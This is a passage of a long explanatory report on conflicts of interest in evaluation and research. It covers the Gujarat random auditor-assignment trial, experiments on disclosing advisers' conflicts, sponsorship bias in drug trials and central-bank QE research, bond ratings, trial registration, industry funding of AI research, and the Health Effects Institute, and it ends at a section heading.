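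Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new auditing system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. The researchers paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained, from a central pool they had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor had come.

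In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. Auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit if their readings were among the half closest to the colleges', 40,000 if they were in the next quarter and 35,000 if they were in the least accurate quarter. The average stayed at 45,000. Near the end of that year the researchers also had the colleges take readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

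Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust in chimney gases. When the colleges measured, 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An invented figure just under the limit protects the client, and a regulator is unlikely to question it. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher for the auditors than for the colleges.

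Under the new system, this gap shrank by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued. For dust, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under the old and new systems at once. The same firm reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at factories that had not hired it, so the difference was probably not just because the new system attracted more honest auditors.

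Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the smaller fall in air pollution could have been due to chance.

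Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since those factories had violated the limits before.

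### Which part of the reform mattered

The trial does not show that ending direct payment by the factory works by itself, because every factory in the treatment group got central payment, random assignment of auditors and back-checks together. The new system also paid auditors more, with a flat fee almost twice the usual price. Testing each part separately would have required far more factories than the two regions had.

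Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe the auditor assigned to it. And if the researchers had assigned auditors at random without changing the fee, it would often not have covered the cost of the measurements.

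The higher fee gave auditors little reason to start measuring. The researchers estimated that doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing readings. The new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one, so auditors would usually have made more money by continuing to invent readings, as long as nobody found out.

There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus because it began a year later. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system gradually declined, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When the bonus took effect at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The timing was not randomised, so anything else that changed for those factories then could also explain the jump. Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks mattered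 too. At factories under the old system, where auditors had not expected any checks, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their clients.

A parallel experiment suggests that inspecting factories more often achieves less. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report for one of the trial's funders. Retired staff of the regulator made extra visits to a random half of a larger group of factories, roughly doubling inspections from two to four a year. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but in the preliminary analysis their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

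The Gujarat audits are also an easier case than most research. The rules told auditors which pollutants to measure, how to measure them and how to report the results, so whoever controlled the audit had little say in the question or the method. A second team could find the right answer within two weeks. Back-checking an institute's two-year study of whether a worktop sealant causes asthma would take another two-year study, and the institute could have slanted the first one through its design without misreporting any numbers. The trial is therefore strong evidence about false measurement but much weaker evidence about the choice of what to measure.

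### The reform after the trial

The regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued the revised version in January 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped to pay for the trial, the new scheme included random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic experts. J-PAL adds that the factories pay the fixed cost and that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which factory. In J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Duflo welcomed the adoption of "key components" of the tested system. The phrase fits, since neither organisation lists the accuracy bonus among the changes. Random assignment lasted until at least 2020, when, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), the regulator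 announced that it would again allot auditors "through randomization".

3ie and J-PAL have an interest in the reform's success, and neither gives figures for how accurate the statewide audits became. India's public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, gave a more critical assessment in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. It reviewed 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019 and found that their figures did not match those from the regulator's inspections and from continuous monitors on the chimneys. Only six of the audits calculated the factory's total emissions, and five of those did so incorrectly. The regulator had not pursued the omissions with the environmental auditors, and it did not publish the audits. The Comptroller and Auditor General concluded that the scheme's purpose "is defeated".

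This does not overturn the trial, because the 26 sites included power stations, refineries and cement works, which are far larger than the factories that Duflo and her colleagues studied, and the chapter does not report how big the mismatches were or whether they favoured the factories. Its findings do suggest how such a reform can weaken over time. Random assignment takes little work once the software exists, but somebody has to read the reports and act on them. In 2018 the state government cut the regulator's posts from 728 to 505, although its workload had grown several-fold in a decade.

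In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules that also assign auditors at random. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, two law students criticise the rules for letting a government officer's report prevail whenever it conflicts with an auditor's, and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. At the end of December the ministry was still choosing the agency that would run the scheme.

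### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Changing who pays the evaluator is expensive, and the people who benefit from the old system tend to resist it. Disclosure is cheap, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. Disclosure is meant to lead readers to allow for the source's interest. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the reader does this perfectly because she knows exactly how biased the source is.

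Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain gives the details in his dissertation of the same name. The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either estimators, who guessed how much money a jar held, or advisers, who helped them. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more the closer their guesses were to the true amount.

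In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more the higher the guess was relative to the jar's real value, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Estimators in one of these two groups weren't told about the conflict. Those in the other saw a line in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. All advisers could earn a little extra by privately writing down their own best estimate, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they advised. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

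| How the adviser was paid | Average suggestion | Amount above the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated their suggestions, and those whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more than twice as much as those whose conflict was not. To do as well as an estimator who wasn't told about the conflict, one who read the disclosure would have had to subtract $4 more from the adviser's suggestion.

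Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate it to compensate. Or the adviser may feel that misleading the listener is acceptable after warning them, an effect they call moral licensing.

Cain and colleagues also concluded that listeners generally discount biased advice too little, partly because they have to guess how far the adviser's interest has moved the advice. A number is also hard to ignore once seen. In a separate experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, and others read that it was random or that its source might have had a motive. The suggestions pulled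 the answers strongly up or down, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

The finding about advisers has held up better than the finding about listeners. In 2019, Sah published a direct replication of the main study from a 2011 follow-up by the same three researchers, and advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed. But she found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate, or made them discount the advice more. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, quotes her as saying that the 2011 study had not found this either. So disclosure can make advice worse, but it is much less certain that the person who receives it usually ends up worse off.

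Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020) discuss three in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. Koch and Schmidt let advisers build a reputation over several rounds. Church and Kuang let listeners punish bad advice. Sah found less bias where advisers worked under a strong norm of putting the client first. Cain and Banker object that in all three, advisers often had to tell an obvious lie to give biased advice. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it, which the feedback then exposed. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener who asked for an adviser to be punished always got their way if the advice had been bad.

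Cain is defending his own earlier results, though Church and Kuang had acknowledged the same limitation in theirs. The two sets of experiments do not really conflict. Disclosure seems to restrain advisers who expect to be caught, and to free those who can claim an honest mistake. Most research is closer to the second situation. A scientist who defines a case of asthma in a way that favours her sponsor's product has told no lie that feedback could expose, and she may not know that her definition is biased.

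Some of the laboratory effects probably do not carry over to published research. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who hear an adviser disclose a conflict of interest may feel pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure eases when they can decide in private, as readers of a report can. Reputation also matters more to an institute than to a student playing an adviser in a single session. But in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect and still warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse. They add that such a rule may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

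In the last experiment in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), listeners corrected better for biased advice when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. A second figure from a disinterested source shows the reader roughly how large the correction should be, which no statement of interests can do.

### Doctors and industry funding

Expert readers of published research, unlike the students, can look at the methods as well as the funder. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, wrote summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs and sent them to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 replied. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low rigour and named as its funder a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research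 agency), or nobody. The researchers chose the combination at random so they could compare doctors' reactions to the same trial with different funders.

Describing a trial as highly rather than moderately rigorous tripled the odds that the doctors would be willing to prescribe the drug. Naming a company as the funder cut those odds by about a third compared with naming no funder, and by about half compared with naming the government agency. It also lowered the doctors' opinion of the trial's rigour, although the description of the methods was the same. The effect was about as large for the most rigorous trials as for the least rigorous.

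A trial's rigor still mattered more than who funded it. Multiplying the two effects gives a highly rigorous trial funded by a company odds about 1.6 times those of a moderately rigorous one funded by the government.

Jeffrey Drazen, then the editor of the journal that published the study, argued in an accompanying editorial that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data, whoever had paid for it. This goes too far, because a doctor reading a summary cannot tell whether the company ran three other trials and published none of them, and one who suspects it did has good reason to doubt even an excellent trial. How much doctors should discount sponsored trials depends on how much their results differ from those of other trials, which an experiment with imaginary drugs cannot measure. Two parts of the doctors' reaction are harder to defend. They rated identical methods as less rigorous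 when industry had funded the trial, and they gave industry no extra credit for good design, though a large trial with a sound comparison leaves a sponsor fewer ways to bias the result.

Some of these doctors may have been too skeptical, unlike the students in the coin-jar experiment, who trusted too much. Both groups learned from the disclosure that bias was possible, but not how large it was. The doctors were also only saying what they would do about hypothetical drugs, and nearly half of those invited did not respond.

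### Open science labels and trust

A non-neutral body might hope to escape this penalty by opening its work to inspection. The experiments so far give it only modest encouragement.

Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Preregistration on Trust in Empirical Research Findings*, tested whether academics trust a result more when the study was preregistered. They had preregistered their own study, and a journal had accepted the plan before they collected any data. The results from 209 academics were too ambiguous to support a conclusion. The researchers discarded 68% of the completed questionnaires because the experimental manipulation had not worked on those respondents, which left the study too small. That failure is itself informative, because academics should be the readers most likely to notice a preregistration and know what it is for.

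Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022), in *Open Science and Public Trust in Science*, studied the situation closest to that of a research body with funders or interests of its own. They surveyed 504 members of the German public and ran an experiment with another 588. They tested whether people trust research more when its materials, data and code are open, and whether openness makes up for the trust that researchers lose by taking private money. The survey suggested that openness raises trust, and the experiment supported this less consistently. The researchers found no evidence in either study that openness reduced the effect of private funding.

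Openness does not seem to restore lost trust quickly either. Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), in *No Replication, No Trust?*, found that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its findings had failed to replicate. Telling them that psychologists had since become more transparent did not significantly restore their trust, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

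All three teams measured how people react to being told that research is open, not the effect of somebody checking it. Hardly any readers download the data. The public's weak response isn't entirely bad news, because if a label greatly raised trust, a dishonest body could earn that trust by posting useless files. An institute that publishes its data and code lets specialists find its mistakes, which is a reason to believe the institute even if most people never hear about the release.

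### Changing reports and changing readers

In the Gujarat payment trial, researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and the audit reports became more accurate. The disclosure experiments mostly changed how people regarded a report, sometimes in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. When disclosure affected the advice itself, it made the advice worse unless the adviser could expect to be exposed.

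Gujarat's old audit system also shows what can happen when a known conflict of interest is left in place. The rules required factories to pay their auditors, so the payments were no secret. The regulator reasonably concluded that the reports were worthless and gave them little more than a formal review. An honest auditor who found a serious violation would have had trouble getting anyone to act on it and would probably have lost the client.

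## Comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored research

Most of the evidence about sponsored research comes from sorting published studies by who paid for them, because nobody assigns a drug company's research money at random, as economists could assign auditors to factories in Gujarat. Such comparisons cover thousands of real studies, far more than any experiment. But sponsors choose what to fund, so the studies they pay for may differ from others in ways unrelated to pressure or bias.

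### Drug and device studies

Medicine has the longest record of these comparisons because most clinical trial reports declare their funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, in which analysts collect the trials of a class of drugs, divide them by funder and compare the outcomes. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues pooled 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials, in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017).

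These comparisons mainly use the risk ratio, which here is the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did.

| Feature of the study | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
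| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

The interval for harms is too wide to support any conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

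Cochrane's reviewers also checked whether sponsored trials were of lower quality. The standard tools for judging a trial's risk of bias cover whether the researchers assigned patients at random, hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding), followed patients to the end and reported every planned outcome. Sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding and equally well on the rest. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that these tools cannot explain. That is plausible, because the tools do not cover whether the comparison treatment was weak or the trial too short.

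Companies might choose to test drugs that are more likely to work, which could produce a gap that quality scores don't explain, even without bias. Suppose that public funders test drugs with a 45% chance of working, and that companies, with their own money at risk, test only those with a 57% chance. Even if every trial were perfect and honest, the risk ratio would be 57/45, or 1.27. The low agreement between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way, since a better drug should improve both. But that finding is based on six papers, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1.

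Comparing trials within the same meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of trials on one question) helps narrow the possible explanations for the gap, since these trials test similar treatments on similar patients. Preliminary figures from such a comparison suggest that commercially funded trials report odds ratios about 10% more favourable than other trials (interval 4% to 16%). Some of the gap therefore seems to remain when trials address roughly the same question, though they can still differ in dose, duration and comparator.

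*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with another drug. The conclusions favoured the drug under test in 49% of the trials and the comparator in 15%. Readers can seldom tell what a trial's sponsor did. Only 20 of the 95 papers that declared industry funding described the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped with the paper.

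Among more recent trials with industry money, those funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor more often than those with mixed funding. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%; odds ratio 2.9, confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4). Favourable trials probably attract more citations, so these percentages probably overstate how often industry-funded trials favour the sponsor. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference, with conclusions favouring the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of the rest, though only 50 trials lacked one.

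### Reviews of passive smoking

Sponsors' tendency to study what is likely to succeed cannot explain why reviewers disagree about the same body of evidence. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 to see whether a review's conclusion was associated with its quality, its authors' affiliations or some other characteristic.

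According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news report on the study, authors with ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. That number is an odds ratio, and reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the contrast. If 10% of unaffiliated reviews had reached this conclusion, odds 88 times as high would mean that about 91% of industry-affiliated reviews had too. The contrast is still far larger than any in the drug trials.

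The money may not have changed anyone's mind, since tobacco companies could look for scientists who already doubted the danger, much as the makers of heart drugs found Morganroth. Either way, a reader who judged the evidence by counting the reviews on each side would be misled. She couldn't easily have corrected for the funding, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose it. Very few of the reviews were systematic, meaning that they used a stated method to find and select studies. Without one, a reviewer has wide freedom over which studies to include.

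Systematic methods do not remove the pattern entirely. A researcher who had examined meta-analyses told Healio (2023) that they were more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the study or its authors had industry funding.

### Central banks and their own policies

Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have bought bonds and other assets on a huge scale to support output and inflation, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Their own economists have written much of the research on whether it works. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compares the findings of central bankers with those of academics in 54 studies, by 116 authors, of QE's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

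On average, the studies put the peak effect of a quantitative easing (QE) programme on output at 1.57%. After adjusting for the country studied and for the number and experience of the authors, papers written entirely by central bankers reported an effect 0.72 percentage points larger than papers written entirely by academics. The average effect on the price level was 1.42%, and the gap between the two groups was 1.28 points. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts.

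Fabo and colleagues examined whether the authors' careers could explain the difference. Among 33 cases in which a central bank author later had a career update, an estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. The association was no longer statistically significant when they added authors with no recorded update within five years, a change they attributed to out-of-date CVs.

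The German Bundesbank's leaders opposed quantitative easing, so its papers offer a test of whether researchers' findings follow their bank's position. Its researchers reported effects on output 0.88 points smaller than academics did, but only two of its papers covered output. Of the 24 central banks whose research heads answered a survey, nine had management review every paper before release, and eight involved the bank's board in approving papers at least sometimes. These practices give a bank editorial control over research on its own policy, although a review by management may also just improve a paper.

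Economists who believe in policy intervention may be more likely to take jobs at central banks. Fabo and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for or against this. They found that central bankers judged their own bank's programme no more favourably than another bank's. This is slight evidence against the idea that central bankers were simply defending their employer, but few papers studied more than one programme.

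The size of the gap is disputed. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, showed that it depends heavily on a few very large estimates, all from papers with many central bank authors. They scaled every estimate to purchases worth 1% of GDP. With ordinary regression, which squares each error and so gives extreme values a lot of weight, the gap in the peak effect on output was 0.16 percentage points. A regression based on medians reduced it to 0.06, and a method still more resistant to outliers reduced it to 0.02. They could not distinguish either of these smaller gaps from zero. The findings about careers and language held up.

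Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023), in a reply also titled *Fifty shades of QE*, objected to playing down the large estimates. These came from competent, widely cited papers, some of which Ben Bernanke and other central bankers had relied on in speeches. The gap was also positive at every point in the range of estimates, from 0.77 points near the bottom to 1.87 near the top for the total peak effect on output, although most of these differences were not statistically significant.

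The outlying papers are influential, so it matters whether they are right, but their influence is not evidence that working for a central bank made their estimates larger. The typical central bank paper may be only slightly more optimistic than the typical academic one, even though the most optimistic papers come disproportionately from central banks.

Both teams have ties to central banks, and three of the papers in the sample are by Weale or Wieladek. Outsiders can still follow the argument because Fabo and colleagues published their full dataset. Weale and Wieladek used it to reproduce the summary statistics before disputing the conclusions.

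### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Central bankers and academics differ in many ways besides their employer. A cleaner comparison would follow one evaluator through a change in who pays it, and bond ratings provide such a case. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

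When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, a summary of the work by Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a rating category. That was enough to lower a borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring higher fees, where S&P had more to gain, or bonds with lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of a good grade.

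Higher ratings may still be accurate, because a company that pays an agency may also tell it more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the same episode this way. After the change, the agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings tended to precede higher profits.

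These findings make it hard to call the whole increase inflation. The pattern across bonds doesn't resolve the question either, since weaker companies have both more reason to press for a good rating and more to explain to the agency in private. In Gujarat, the colleges' measurements showed directly that the auditors' readings were false. Jiang and colleagues instead compared the ratings with those of another agency, which was itself paid by issuers. Their comparison is good evidence that the fee changed the ratings, but weaker evidence that it made them worse.

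### Trials before and after registration

If selective reporting is common, favourable findings should become rarer once researchers have to commit in advance to what they will report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this change in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded each trial at more than $500,000 a year.

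Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had publicly registered their main outcome before publication, and none of the earlier ones had, so the comparison does not show whether the drop was due to registration or to something else that changed around 2000.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Later trials did not use tougher comparators, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of earlier trials. Unpublished failures are an unlikely cause, because omitting them would have made results look better, and most large trials get published anyway. Industry had not withdrawn either. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those 23 found no benefit. Industry support evidently doesn't guarantee a favorable result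 when a public institute runs the trial and the outcome measure is chosen in advance, but too few trials lacked industry support for a proper comparison.

The main outcomes in their list of trials also changed. More than half of the earlier trials used an indirect measure, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while only four of the later ones did. Indirect measures are often easier to improve. But even among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share that found a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

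Kaplan and Irvin accept that better routine care may account for part of the decline. A new treatment has less to add when patients are already doing well. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. It may have funded questions that were truly open.

The later trials provide the most direct evidence for the effect of registration. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered one. If the investigators had been free to pick the main outcome afterwards, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

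Low success rates are also normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them and found a significant benefit from the treatment in 33. By that standard, the earlier heart trials look unusually successful and the later ones somewhat less successful than usual.

### Registered reports in psychology

A researcher who registers a trial can still leave a disappointing study unpublished. With a registered report, however, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish whatever they find. According to the Center for Open Science, reviewers in the second review consider only whether the researchers did what they had proposed and interpreted the results responsibly.

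Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. They checked whether each paper reported support for its first hypothesis. In the ordinary articles 96% did, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

Most psychologists have no sponsor with a product to sell, though they want to publish and believe in their own ideas. Yet the ratio between these two percentages is about 2.2, much larger than the 1.27 for sponsorship in medicine. The fields and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but a literature can fill with favourable results without commercial money.

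Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of question. Researchers may prefer a registered report when they expect a null result, for instance when they repeat a finding they doubt. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) reduced this problem by matching each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two standard articles. The registered reports again supported their hypotheses less often. However, matching does not show what the researchers expected, and O'Mahony does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

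Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a weaker record. A comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 matched studies that were not preregistered found nearly the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants instead of 116. Larger samples are better at detecting real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

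Researchers also often depart from their plans. Peter Clayson, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, and his team traced 385 preregistrations and registered reports of studies that recorded electrical activity in the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Only 92 had led to published papers so far, and only 15 of those followed the registered plan in full. Clayson attributes most deviations to haste rather than bad faith. Preregistration gives little protection to readers who never compare the plan with the paper, and no one can learn much from the studies that have not been published.

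### Industry funding in AI research

There is little evidence on whether funding changes results in AI research as a whole. Several recent studies measure how much industry pays for or what kind of work it supports. But unlike the papers in Cochrane's review, none of the studies discussed here compares the findings of funded and unfunded researchers on the same question.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. These papers have a growing citation impact and increasingly cite other industry-funded work. This insularity could spread a shared bias, but it could also mean that only a few companies can afford to study the largest models and so have to cite one another.

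*Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examines which AI models scientists use, in a sample of roughly 100,000 papers, most of them in computer science. The rate of work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, was 5 percentage points higher among publicly funded papers. Industry involvement made no significant difference in the main sample. Funding explained little of the variation, far less than the year and the field did. A company's money might still influence which questions researchers choose within a field, and these figures would not show that.

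Worries about bias in AI findings therefore rest mostly on analogy with other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of language-technology research, cites clinical trials and nutrition, where studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to favour the sponsor. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) draws on research into drugs, soft drinks and tobacco, and warns that technology companies can fund researchers whose views suit them and then not interfere with their work.

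The analogy between drug trials and AI research is reasonable because the incentives are similar, but the effect of sponsorship may differ in size. Drug trials share a common form, testing whether a treatment beats a comparator. AI papers often present their authors' own new method, so nearly all of them report an improvement, whoever paid. Counting favourable papers would not reveal selective reporting by a developer that tries many private versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best score.

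It is also hard to find a comparison group without industry ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 analysis by Abdalla and Abdalla in which a large majority of the computer science academics examined had at some time worked for a big technology company or received funding from one. It also reports that a prominent proposal for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta. If analysts sorted papers by declared funding alone, they would count many papers by authors with such ties as unsponsored, and any real difference between the groups would look smaller than it is.

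## Histories of research funded by the industries it studies

Comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored studies record who paid, but rarely who chose the project, held the data or could block publication. The history of a single organisation can provide these details and show whether the industry's opponents came to accept the results. In three well-documented cases, an industry paid for research into harm its own products might do, and promised that outside scientists would be in charge. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from vehicle makers and the US government. The Council for Tobacco Research passed cigarette companies' money to medical scientists. In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study, Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with university researchers to measure the platforms' effect on politics.

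### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 the US Congress required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed people's health. The companies were on bad terms with their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and each side used research mainly to defend its own position. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Daniel Greenbaum called this "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. When he wrote this, Greenbaum was president of the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit that grew out of talks between the head of the EPA and the carmakers' chief executives and opened in 1980.

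Dewatripont and Tirole's model supports paying an advocate on each side. The EPA and the carmakers had roughly this arrangement before 1980, and it worked badly, perhaps because the EPA was both an advocate and the judge. The institute replaced it with two-sided funding, in which parties with opposed interests jointly pay for one body. The institute has typically received half its money from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers, of which there were 28 in 2000. A finding that exhaust is harmless would suit the carmakers, and a finding that it kills would support the EPA's rules, so each sponsor has a reason to watch for bias in the other's favour.

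The sponsors have little power over individual studies. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of directors, whose first chair, Archibald Cox, was best known as the Watergate prosecutor. The board appoints two committees of scientists without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee invites proposals, selects the best through competition and oversees the work. The Review Committee, which has different members, examines each finished report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. Scientists who have chosen a study and supervised it for years will probably want it to look worthwhile, so the institute has others judge it.

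Researchers may publish in journals as they like, but they must also give the institute a full report of every analysis they ran. The institute publishes these reports, with the commentaries, whether or not the study found an effect. This rule addresses selective reporting, which a promise of academic freedom would not, since researchers could still choose to leave results unpublished. The institute takes no position on policy. According to Greenbaum, its board worried that if it did, people would read later results as support for that position.

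The sponsors have a say in the five-year plan that sets the institute's priorities, and they decide every five years whether to renew its funding. They can therefore influence which questions the institute studies, but not which researchers it chooses or how the conclusions are worded.

Congress asked for an outside assessment early on. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the federal government's auditors, found that officials at the EPA and in industry considered the institute's work credible, objective and of high quality. The auditors agreed about the quality and saw no reason to stop the funding. But the institute had completed only four projects, with 49 under way, and the officials who praised it worked for its sponsors. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy, and the auditors suggested more dialogue between the agency and the institute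 to raise that share. A sponsor that cannot choose projects will sometimes pay for research it has no use for, and the obvious remedy is to give it more influence over the choice.

### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

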